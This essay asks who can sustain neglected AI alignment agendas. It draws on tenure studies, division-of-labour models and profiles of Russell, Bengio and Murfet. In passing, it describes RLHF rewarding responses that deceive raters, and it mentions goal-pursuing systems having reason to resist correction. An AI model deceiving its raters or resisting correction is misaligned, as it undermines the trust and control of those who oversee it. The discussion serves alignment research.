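# Who should carry unfashionable AI alignment agendas: tenure, independence and career risk

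## Unfashionable alignment agendas and the cost of working on them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers, for example, ways of containing a system that nobody has managed to align. Alignment researchers disagree about how to do the job, partly because they disagree about what sort of system they will have to align. Their work has split into agendas, which are sustained research programmes that each have their own account of how to achieve alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about seventy safety agendas active in the year to November 2025. The borders between them are rough. Some agendas are defined by a shared method, some by a shared aim, and some by little more than a group of people who work together.

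Most of the field now does empirical alignment, which means experiments on existing AI models. For example, a researcher trains a language model in a certain way, measures how often it misleads its users, then changes the training and measures again. Agent foundations instead uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals, trust and rational choice are, and its researchers hope this will support alignment later on. A typical question is under what conditions a system that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals after doing so. Experiments on current models may illustrate that question, but they can hardly settle it for systems that do not exist yet. The work produces definitions and theorems, often after years, and a manager hiring for an AI company's training team may not know how to evaluate them.

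### Where the researchers are

Arb Research estimated staffing for most agendas in full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one. The table lists the large agendas and some of the smallest.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour by further training on its outputs | More than 500 |
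| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained network | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model in use | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to find out how they fail | 100+ |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models are able to do | 100+ |
| Heuristic explanations | Look for formal explanations of networks that predict rare, extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
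| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds form concepts, and when those concepts translate | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | Design powerful predictive systems that do not act as agents | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study when a self-modifying system keeps its goals | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI | 3 |

On these figures, iterative alignment has more than 160 people for every one on the learning-theoretic agenda. The numbers are rough because Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also let the same person appear under several agendas, so adding up the column would count some people more than once. They gave no figure for agent foundations as a whole, or for assistance games, an agenda about systems that help people while uncertain what those people want.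 But an error of a factor of two or three in either direction would not change the overall comparison much.

Agendas are spread unevenly across problems as well as methods. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a companion page to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, matches agendas to problems that one school of alignment researchers considers central. It lists 29 agendas that address the worry that goals learned in training will go wrong in new situations, six that address the worry that a system pursuing a goal has reason to resist correction, and none that address the worry that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complicated for people to check.

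An unfashionable agenda here means one with few researchers, few jobs and little funding compared with the main lines of work, whatever its merit. A holdout is a researcher who stays on such an agenda after most colleagues have left it or declined to join. A small agenda is not necessarily unfashionable. Arb estimated that only 10 to 50 people were working on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, but that agenda was new and papers were arriving quickly.

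### Why a field might want holdouts

The people who left alignment agendas that now have few researchers may have been right to leave, but it does not follow that everyone should.

The classic argument comes from *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. He imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that one is more likely to work, so they all pick that one. But only the other method could have found the structure, so they never find it. Choices that were sensible for each chemist were bad for the community as a whole. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which seemed to face insuperable physical objections in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it anyway. Kitcher allows that du Toit may have been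 unreasonable to do so, but still thinks geology was better off because he did.

For example, suppose 100 alignment researchers all work on the main approach and give it a 50% chance of success. The hundredth person adds very little, so moving one researcher to a rival approach that had nobody lowers the main approach's chance by only 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the move also gives the rival a 1% chance. If at most one of the two approaches can succeed, which Kitcher assumes to keep the algebra simple, the chances add, and the field's total rises from 50% to 50.9%. If the two succeed or fail independently, the total still rises, but only to 1 − (0.501 × 0.99), or about 50.4%.

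How many people should move? Kitcher's simplest model gives each approach a chance of success p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff, n is the number of people on it and k measures how quickly extra people help. With N people in all, the best number to keep on the stronger approach is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and some division of labour is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Take 100 people, k = 0.05, and a rival with a tenth of the main approach's prospects (5% against 50%). The formula sends 27 people to the rival, and the field's chance of success goes from 49.7% to 52.4%. That is a good deal more than a token holdout, for an approach everyone agrees is ten times worse.

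Kitcher argues that ordinary ambition may be enough to get someone to move to the rival approach. Suppose that when an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting the credit. In the first example, the main approach has a 50% chance of success and 100 people working on it, so each has a 0.5% chance of getting the credit. A researcher working alone on the rival approach would have a 1% chance. Someone who cared only about credit would therefore move, and the field would be better off.

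Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a related case for the custom of giving almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that the custom serves to allocate researchers among programmes, and that it suits problems where a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that researchers would also spread out if every programme earned credit for its expected usefulness. But winner-takes-all credit keeps more of them on the stronger programmes, where they are more likely to come first.

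These arguments carry over only partly to alignment. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when it arrives. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but alignment researchers have no agreed test of whether a theory will hold for systems much more capable than today's. Credit therefore tends to go to work that other researchers can judge now, and those judgements can be badly wrong even in fields with better tests. Romero cites the case of the biotechnology company Amgen, which tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and found that only 11% held up, although the failures had been cited about as often as the successes.

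The other difficulty is critical mass. The 1% figure in the example depends on one person being able to make progress alone. If an approach yields almost nothing until a group has formed, Kitcher's self-interested scientists can get stuck, because none of them gains by switching alone. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. This suggests that the choice between a lone theorist and an institute is about more than money. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) considers further ways in which the credit system can leave far too many people on one programme.

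Some support also comes from models that don't assume scientists know the odds. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn how valuable each is only by trying it or watching others. "Followers", who leaned towards what others had already found, did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had taken, did far better than either, and in mixed populations they also made followers more productive.

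Unlike a simulated maverick, however, a real researcher comparing 0.5% with 1% needs an income while waiting for either prize, and both are distant.

### The career cost

Career cost is the expected loss of pay, jobs and reputation from choosing an unfashionable agenda over a mainstream one. A simple formula will do for most purposes:

career cost = (chance of producing nothing an employer counts) × (loss if that happens)

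A theorist may spend three years showing that a promising idea cannot work, which is useful to know, and still have nothing that a hiring committee recognises as an achievement. The committee's own beliefs can also affect its decision. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models promotion by tenured scientists who somewhat favour candidates with beliefs like their own. In the model, this bias can keep a false theory going. The same bias would make a newcomer's good work on an unfashionable agenda more likely to go unrecognised.

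Suppose, again with invented figures, that a newcomer and a tenured professor each have an 80% chance of producing nothing an employer would give them credit for. If that happened, the newcomer would lose $260,000, or two years of pay at $130,000, while retraining and looking for work. Tenure is a permanent academic post that a university can end only for serious cause or in exceptional circumstances, so the professor would lose only $20,000 in missed pay rises and summer pay.

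- Newcomer: 0.8 × $260,000 = $208,000
- Tenured professor: 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000

The newcomer's cost is thirteen times the professor's, though both face the same odds. A stricter estimate would subtract the risk that mainstream work also fails. If that risk were 30% for both, the costs would fall to $130,000 for the newcomer and $10,000 for the professor, and the ratio would stay the same.

These figures make the trouble with relying on credit fairly clear. Moving to the rival approach raised a researcher's chance of the prize by half a percentage point, so the prize would have to be worth $41.6 million to the newcomer to repay a cost of $208,000. It would have to be worth only $3.2 million to the professor. Expected value probably also makes the newcomer's position look better than it is, since a person with no savings may be unable to survive the bad outcome, however good the average.

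The career risk of an unfashionable agenda can be reduced by lowering either the chance of having nothing to show or the loss if that happens. Intermediate results that outsiders can judge reduce the chance. Runway, the time a researcher or organisation can continue on money already secured, reduces the loss, because someone with a year's funding left can look for a job before the pay stops. An exit option, a realistic way back to a good post if the agenda fails, also reduces the loss. Tenure provides a good deal of both runway and an exit option, though whether tenured professors actually take more risks is a separate, empirical question.

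### Being better at the work, and giving up less to do it

When someone works on a neglected agenda, the field gives up the other work that person could have done. The case for the professor looks easy so far because we have considered only the risk to the researcher's career.

Suppose that in a year a professor can produce either 1 unit of neglected work or 4 units of mainstream work, while a newcomer can produce 0.5 or 1. The professor is better at both, which economists call absolute advantage. Comparative advantage belongs to whoever gives up the least other valuable work by doing the task. A unit of neglected work from the professor costs the field 4 units of mainstream work. The same unit from newcomers takes two of them for a year and costs only 2. With one professor and two newcomers available, the choice looks like this:

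| Who does the neglected work | Neglected work | Mainstream work | Career cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor | 1 | 2 | $16,000 |
| Both newcomers | 1 | 4 | $416,000 |

The newcomers have a comparative advantage in the unfashionable work, but the professor would face a lower career cost. Sending the newcomers saves 2 units of mainstream work and adds $400,000 in career cost, so on these invented numbers it makes sense only if a unit is worth more than $200,000. Even then, the field gets the benefit while the two young people bear the risk, unless somebody compensates them.

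The example is sensitive to its inputs, especially the newcomer's 0.5 units a year, which is doubtful because two half-units of work may not add up to one full unit. If the agenda needs a depth of mathematics that takes ten years to acquire, a newcomer might manage only 0.1 units a year, and would then give up 10 units of mainstream work for each neglected unit. The professor would then have the comparative advantage as well, and the conflict would disappear. The result depends so much on the particular agenda and people that it is hard to get further by arithmetic.

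### Five kinds of carrier

A carrier is the person or organisation that keeps an agenda going. In alignment, there have been roughly five kinds. Tenured professors have the least to lose, but their doctoral students are newcomers, who take on some of the career risk when they are recruited to an unfashionable agenda. Senior researchers without tenure rely on their reputation to find another position, and may be able to bring a group with them, as Kitcher's laboratory director does. Independent theorists live on grants, often with little money in reserve and no employer to fall back on. Dedicated institutes can gather a critical mass of researchers and pay salaries, but a single decision can affect everyone there, as when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, closed its agent foundations team. Newcomers may sacrifice the smallest amount of mainstream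 work, but they usually have the most to lose.

Comparing actual cases requires the same five facts about each. The first is who paid, since a university salary, a grant and a researcher's own savings put the risk on different people. The second is how long the support lasted, because theoretical work is slow and an agenda that stopped after eighteen months may never have been properly tested. The third is what the work produced, including negative results. The fourth is what ended or sustained the effort, such as a funder's decision, a change of mind or a better offer elsewhere. The fifth is what the people involved lost by doing the work, which is usually the hardest to document because someone who ran out of money and took a job in another field seldom writes about it.

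## What tenure does to research risk: the study of 12,000 US faculty

Tenured professors have the least to lose professionally by pursuing an unfashionable agenda, but this helps the agenda only if they use their freedom to take risks. The largest test so far, *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025), followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after.

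### The people and the measures

Tripodi and colleagues started with a census of about 314,000 faculty at US universities that grant doctorates. They identified people whose title changed from assistant to associate professor, which they treated as the moment of tenure. They kept those promoted between 2012 and 2015, so that everyone had five years of later work, and matched them to their publications. They left out the humanities, where books often count for more than articles. The sample therefore excludes philosophy, which matters here because agent foundations draws on it heavily, but it includes mathematics and computer science.

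The sample includes only faculty who got tenure. It leaves out assistant professors who pursued an unpopular idea and lost their jobs over it, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often pursuing such ideas ends a career.

The researchers measured impact by counting "hits", meaning papers among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. To measure novelty, they scored each pair of journals in a paper's reference list by how often other papers cite the two together, compared with chance. They counted a paper as novel if the 10th percentile of its pair scores fell below zero, which means its more unusual pairs appeared less often than chance would predict. A paper that cites both a voting theory journal and a fluid dynamics journal would probably qualify.

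That measure compares a paper with the whole of science. To see what was new to each professor, Tripodi and colleagues also linked any two of the professor's papers that shared references, then used an algorithm to sort the linked papers into topics. They could then see which topics each professor kept, dropped or started after tenure.

### More novelty and fewer hits

Publication rates climb steeply before tenure and typically peak the year before it. On average, they then stay near that peak, but while they hold steady in laboratory-based fields such as biology and chemistry, they fall in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. This is probably because laboratory heads have grants to renew and students who need papers of their own, while a mathematician can slow down without delaying anyone else's work. Very few people in any field stop publishing altogether.

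Output turned at tenure even though people in the sample reached it at very different points, mostly between six and fourteen years after the doctorate, which suggests that age alone does not explain the change. Tripodi and colleagues also compared the professors with researchers outside the tenure system. These included people who had finished a doctorate in the same field and year but had not got tenure, those who had moved to Britain, Germany or France, staff of US government bodies such as national laboratories, and staff at the same universities in posts that did not lead to tenure. Output changed smoothly in all of these groups. People who enter the tenure track are a selected group, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it is fairly good evidence that tenure affects how much people publish.

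Professors published fewer highly cited papers after tenure, and these made up a smaller share of their work, while the share of novel papers rose. They tended to produce their most cited paper before tenure and their most novel one afterwards.

Professors' work became more novel after tenure but produced fewer hits, which is roughly what one would expect if they had started taking bigger risks. The rise in novelty was small, though. When Tripodi and colleagues compared each professor's papers before and after tenure, allowing for subfield, a paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel afterwards. That is one additional novel paper in every 63, which is roughly the number four professors would publish in five years at the sample's average of about 32 papers each over eleven years. When the comparison allowed for journal instead of subfield, the rise was only 0.7 points, which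 suggests that part of the change came from professors publishing in different journals.

Tripodi and colleagues also caution that novelty shows no obvious sharp break at tenure, and that the association does not establish a cause. This considerably weakens the case that tenure leads to more novel research, because the best reason for crediting tenure with the change in output was the sharp break, and novelty only drifts upwards. The comparisons with researchers outside the tenure system don't help either, because they cover how much people published, not how novel it was.

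The average may be the wrong measure, however. A rise of 1.6 points could come from every professor becoming slightly more adventurous, or from a few changing completely while the rest carried on as before. The second pattern would work well for a field that needs a few people to stay with unfashionable agendas.

### Staying on an old topic

Most of this evidence is about exploration, meaning taking up new topics, but someone who sustains an unfashionable agenda has to stay on an old one. A professor who drops a fading alignment agenda for a more active one would count as exploring in these data, even though the fading agenda would have lost a researcher.

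The topic measures come closest to capturing persistence. Nearly every professor kept at least one topic from before tenure, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping that a professor will stick with an agenda. About a third dropped at least one topic, and about two-thirds added at least one.

Less encouragingly, professors in every discipline published fewer papers on their old topics after tenure, even in the laboratory fields, where new topics kept total output steady. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers that continued an old one were less likely to become hits than papers on the new one, and much less likely than the same professor's earlier papers on the old topic. Tenure removes the threat of dismissal, but professors who want their work to be read still have a reason to change topics.

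A tenured holdout, then, would probably work on an unfashionable agenda only part-time. If each professor gave it a fifth of their research time, it would take 15 of them to match the three full-time equivalents that Arb Research counted on the learning-theoretic agenda. Fifteen people working on a problem one day a week may also get less done than three working on it full-time.

Papers that continued an old topic after tenure were, however, more novel than the professor's earlier papers on it. Some professors may have used their security to take a familiar subject in a less conventional direction, which is close to what a good holdout would do. But the study measures novelty only by unusual combinations of cited journals, so a researcher who kept working on an abandoned idea and cited only their own discipline's journals would look conventional.

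The study also has larger gaps. The data don't distinguish booming topics from ones everyone else has left, so the last person on a dying agenda and the thousandth on a popular one both count as continuing. The topic analysis also required at least five papers before tenure and five after, which cut the sample to 8,963. A theorist who published four papers in five years would be missing, and slow theoretical work is the case of most interest here. Tripodi and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would compare how quickly tenured and untenured people left topics that were losing researchers.

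### Economists over a longer period

Five years is a short time to judge a risky project. In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) followed 980 economics and finance professors for ten years after tenure. All of them had passed through leading US departments. They called a paper a "homerun" if it was among the 10% most cited in economics and finance for its year, and a "bomb" if it was among the 10% least cited. If tenure encouraged risk-taking, both might be expected to become more common after it.

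There were more bombs and fewer homeruns after tenure. The number of papers fell by about 30% in the first two years and by another 15% over the next eight. The number of homeruns also fell by 30% in the first two years, and then by another 35%. The share of papers that were homeruns fell from 20% in the tenure year to 15% ten years later. The number of bombs rose by 35% between the second year after tenure and the tenth.

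Some of the early fall is reversion to the mean, because universities tend to grant tenure just after a run of success that was unlikely to last. This could also account for part of the drop in hits that Tripodi and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain a decade-long decline well. Neither does extra committee work, since a busy professor would presumably drop the weakest projects first, and only the weakest papers became more common.

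Brogaard and colleagues conclude that tenured economists take fewer risks, but their results could also reflect bigger risks, because most risky projects fail. If a professor gave up projects with a 20% chance of a homerun for projects with a 2% chance of something far more important, we would expect fewer homeruns and more bombs, as the study found. Brogaard and colleagues partly address this by showing that papers in the top 5% also became rarer, and by checking a group whose papers had all had at least ten years to gather citations. They could still have missed a success so rare that 980 people produced only one or two. On balance, the figures look more like declining effort or quality than greater risk-taking, but they can't rule out the latter.

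The researchers note that trying something innovative and failing "looks a lot like shirking". Economists' models of why rewarding results deters risk rest on the same difficulty, and anyone who supports a holdout will face it. If a professor has gone five years without a result, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they have been stuck on a hard problem or coasting.

After allowing for differences between individuals, Brogaard and colleagues also found that economists were no more likely after tenure than before to work with a new co-author, publish in a new journal or enter a new area. Two-thirds of faculty took up a new topic, but the two results are partly compatible because they use different categories. Brogaard and colleagues sorted journals into a dozen broad areas, such as labour economics and finance, and a professor can change topic several times without leaving one of them.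 The two-thirds figure also lacks a baseline, and many researchers would take up something new in any five years, with or without tenure.

### Age, disruption and attachment to early ideas

Tenured professors are also older than newcomers, and age might matter more than the contract. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied this in a paper that appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2026. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a sample of 12.5 million scholars who published at least three papers each between 1960 and 2020. The central measure is disruption, which is meant to capture whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it:

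D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper without citing its references.

Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% dropped sharply as their careers went on, in every broad field the researchers examined. Novelty, in the sense of new combinations of older work, increased. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, quotes Wu as saying that ageing researchers "tend to recombine things, because as you age, you know more things." The novelty that Tripodi and colleagues found after tenure may therefore simply come from professors getting older and better read.

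Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that the disruption figures deserve very little weight. A paper can score 0.33 from only three later papers, two that cite it alone and one that also cites its references, which is not evidence of a scientific revolution. When Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed the country data behind the *Science* paper, Iraq and Nigeria came top, with more than 56% of papers scoring above zero, against 34% for India and 27% for China. Citing habits seem a likelier explanation than more frequent breakthroughs in Iraq and Nigeria. If habits can produce differences that large between countries, they could also produce differences between young and old researchers.

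The decline with age also depends on how one measures disruption. *Senior Scientists' Disruptive Results Last Longer* (Wang, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of over 40 years. The study examined whether a disruptive paper stayed important or whether later work soon displaced it in turn. The chance of producing a lastingly disruptive paper rose from about 1% early in a career to about 2.2% after 40 years. Fame may explain some of the rise, since senior scientists attract citations and funding more easily. Sam Arts of the University of Leuven warned that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as lasting intellectual influence.

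The *Science* paper's most relevant finding for holdouts is that the work a scientist cites most typically dates from about two years before that scientist's own first paper. The literature they cite also gets about a month older with each year of their career. Researchers seem to form an attachment early and keep it. Wu sees this mainly as slowing new ideas, though he also sees it as one way a field preserves older knowledge. The attachment could keep an unfashionable agenda going. Older researchers also pass it on by steering younger colleagues towards the older literature.

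The same habit can preserve a bad idea as easily as a good one. It also affects recruitment, because a professor who learned an agenda as a student may well stay with it for decades, while one who became known for other work will probably be hard to recruit to it, however secure the job. Evans thinks well-known scholars also come under pressure to return to the work that made them well known.

### The time it takes to get tenure

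All of this concerns people who already have tenure. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* puts the usual review in an assistant professor's fifth or sixth year. Many people first spend several years in temporary research posts, and 85% of the academics in Tripodi's sample reached tenure between six and fourteen years after the doctorate. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate today can therefore expect tenure in eleven to nineteen years, if it comes at all.

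The years before tenure are a poor time to work on something unfashionable. Universities deliberately keep tenure requirements vague, and according to Physics Today, one unwritten requirement is that the candidate be a "good fit". In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, committees somewhat prefer candidates who share their beliefs, and vague requirements would give a real committee plenty of room to act on such a preference. Tripodi and colleagues also found that differences between professors' publication rates shrink as tenure approaches, are smallest the year before it, and then widen again. This is conformity in how much people publish, not necessarily in what they think. Still, a candidate who has to keep up with colleagues' paper counts can hardly spend three years on a problem that may yield nothing.

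The obvious plan of doing mainstream work until tenure and switching afterwards is demanding, because by then the researcher has spent a decade or so developing skills, training students and building a reputation in another area. The evidence on attachment suggests that many will no longer want to switch.

The plan also depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take for AI systems to become capable enough that alignment failures could be catastrophic. If that takes thirty years, a doctoral student could follow the plan and still have more than a decade of secure work left. If it takes ten years, the same student would get tenure too late even on the fastest schedule. If it takes five, someone who became an assistant professor this autumn would be preparing for tenure review at about the time the results were needed. People who take short timelines seriously would do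 better to approach professors who already have tenure, preferably ones who already care about the agenda.

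## Professors with their own agendas: Russell, Bengio and Murfet

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Murfet were already established academics when they took up their alignment agendas, so none of them had to spend a decade qualifying first. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, kept his agenda within the university. Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, stayed a professor in Montreal and also founded a nonprofit. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave up his post.

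### Russell: an assistant that is unsure what people want

AI companies usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more common. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe two problems with this in *AssistanceZero*. A response that fools the rater can score as well as one that helps, so training can reward deception. Training also rewards a highly rated reply whether or not the model has understood the user, which gives it little incentive to ask what the user meant.

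An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters, written θ, that describe what the human wants. The human knows θ and the assistant does not. Both try to maximise

J = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where E is the average over everything that might happen, sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The assistant has to work out θ from what it has seen the human do so far.

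For example, suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that someone wants a cake and a 40% chance that they want pancakes. It gets 1 point for making the right one, loses 1 for making the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking. Making the cake without asking earns 0.2 points on average and asking first earns 0.9, so the assistant asks. It also gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what they actually want, not on what they say afterwards.

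Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to a 2014 paper on "hidden-goal" problems and to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others at Berkeley, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) the same year. For most of the next decade the games stayed tiny, typically grid worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Planning while unsure of the goal quickly requires too much computation, and the assistant also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

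AssistanceZero was an attempt to overcome both obstacles. The researchers built a game based on Minecraft in which an assistant helps a human build a house without seeing the human's plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

A standard training method called PPO did badly. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, uses those predictions to plan. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that had not appeared in training:

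| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

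This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems, but much weaker evidence that they would align a powerful system. A computer can check a Minecraft house block by block against a definite plan, but nobody knows how to write down θ for what a person wants from life, let alone for what a society wants. The assistant also wasn't a language model, although Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might replace RLHF in training one.

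### Bengio: a system that predicts and does not act

Bengio changed his research direction in 2023, after seeing how quickly private companies were moving towards AI with general abilities. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build what he calls Scientist AI. According to LawZero (2025), Scientist AI is meant to understand the world, answer questions about it and lay out its reasoning for people to read. Most leading companies are instead developing agents, which pursue goals by taking actions.

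According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an answer is correct instead of giving a flat answer. This ability could also make it a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action was harmful and block it if that chance exceeded a threshold.

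The threshold is hard to set. Suppose it is 0.1%, and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each carry a 0.05% chance of harm. The guardrail would allow all of them, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 99%. The estimates also have to be accurate for kinds of harm that have never happened, and those are the hardest to check. Still, a tool that only predicts is attractive to anyone worried about systems with goals of their own, but most companies have a commercial reason to build agents instead.

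LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy associated with Google's former chief executive. Bengio estimated that this would last about 18 months, which implies spending about $20 million a year until about December 2026. In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant that brought the total to over $35 million. The extra $5 million would last another three months at the same rate, or less if the staff grew as planned. The grant was for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and Scientist AI itself was still in development.

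LawZero had more than 15 researchers at its launch, but Arb Research estimated that the whole Scientist AI agenda had between one and ten full-time equivalents in 2025. Some of LawZero's researchers may have been working on other things, or the estimate may have been low. LawZero had about $2 million per researcher for those 18 months. That is far more than their salaries would take, so much of it was presumably for computing power and new staff.

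### Murfet: the geometry of learning

Singular learning theory starts from a way neural networks break the assumptions of ordinary statistics. If you change the slope of a straight line fitted to data, its predictions change. But in many neural networks, you can double the weights going into a neuron, halve the weights coming out, and get exactly the same output. Statisticians call a model singular when its parameters can vary like this without changing its output.

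Some solutions leave a model's parameters freer to vary than others, and this affects learning. Singular learning theory measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when a solution has more freedom. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a change would make the model worse. Filan (2024), in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, discusses a model with ten parameters. For such a model, λ is 5 if all ten parameters matter to the solution and 4 if two can vary freely.

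An ideal statistical learner, one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, trades accuracy against this kind of complexity. With n examples, it approximately prefers whichever solution has the lower value of

n × L + λ × ln n

where L is the solution's average error. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 4 and an error of 0.10, while a more complex one has λ = 5 and an error of 0.09. With 100 examples the learner prefers the simple solution. At about 650 examples the small gain in accuracy outweighs the extra complexity, and the learner switches. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in jumps, and that some jumps will hardly show in the overall error.

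Murfet wants to use this to find out which parts of a model's behaviour are deeply embedded. Reasoning and planning help explain much of the data a model learns from, so training may fix them firmly. Good behaviour that developers add later may be shallower, and could be the first to fail in unfamiliar conditions. A measurement that distinguished deep structure from shallow would be useful whatever method produced the behaviour.

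Murfet acknowledges a gap in the argument. The theory describes Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time, and nobody has shown rigorously that the two behave alike. So Murfet and his colleagues looked for the jumps in practice. In a language model with about three million parameters, they found four or five stages of training, mostly invisible in the error curve. By June 2025 they had applied the measure to models of up to seven billion parameters, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* (2025). This is a real advance, but researchers who can find stages in a model are still a long way from knowing whether its good behaviour will last.

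The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the underlying mathematics over about 20 years with his students and a few collaborators, most of them in Japan. Almost none of it came from alignment researchers. Statisticians adopted one of his tools for comparing models, but few people outside his circle studied the theory in depth. When Murfet first opened Watanabe's book, he thought it "can't possibly be true" and put it away. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and results on how reliably networks improve with more data later convinced him that deep learning had scientific depth, and he came back to the book.

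Murfet was slower to see a use for it in alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, emailed to ask whether there was one. Murfet missed the first message, then answered no. He changed his mind as he read more about alignment and talked to a former master's student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. He had also been doing pure mathematics to bring discoveries forward by years or decades, which seemed less worthwhile if machines would soon do the same work for five cents of electricity.

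For these reasons Murfet changed subject, at first without leaving the University of Melbourne. In 2023 he helped to found Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, and became its research director. Timaeus still described him then as a mathematician at the university. He left academia in early 2025 to direct Timaeus's research, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. His Melbourne post was permanent, as Resolution, the organisation he joined next, says he "left tenure in pure mathematics". The University of Sydney still listed him under Melbourne for a seminar in November 2025, so he may have kept some connection, but that would not be the same as having his old job back.

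Murfet's move also took very little away from other alignment work. The professor in the earlier example gave up four units of mainstream alignment research to take up a neglected agenda, whereas Murfet would otherwise have been doing algebraic geometry or logic. A professor from outside the field can therefore have a comparative advantage in neglected work without being especially quick at it.

### What the university provided

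Universities gave all three men time. Assistance games took nine years to go from the 2016 paper to use in Minecraft, and Russell did not have to show a funder a working product in the second year. Murfet, an algebraic geometer, had spent three or four years on singular learning theory by 2024. He started well before he saw any use for it in alignment, when a grant officer would have had little reason to pay him to study Watanabe's work.

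Computing power and engineers were harder to get. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and a team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Laidlaw and colleagues sensibly designed their Minecraft game partly so that academic laboratories could afford to train assistants in it, but this meant the experiment had to fit a university budget.

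A nonprofit can hire full-time staff more easily. Around the time Murfet left Melbourne, Timaeus was advertising for researchers and engineers at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team were forming a new organisation called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Its founders argue that small nonprofits struggle to pay for the engineering that automated research requires, and for the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their strongest models. They therefore aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

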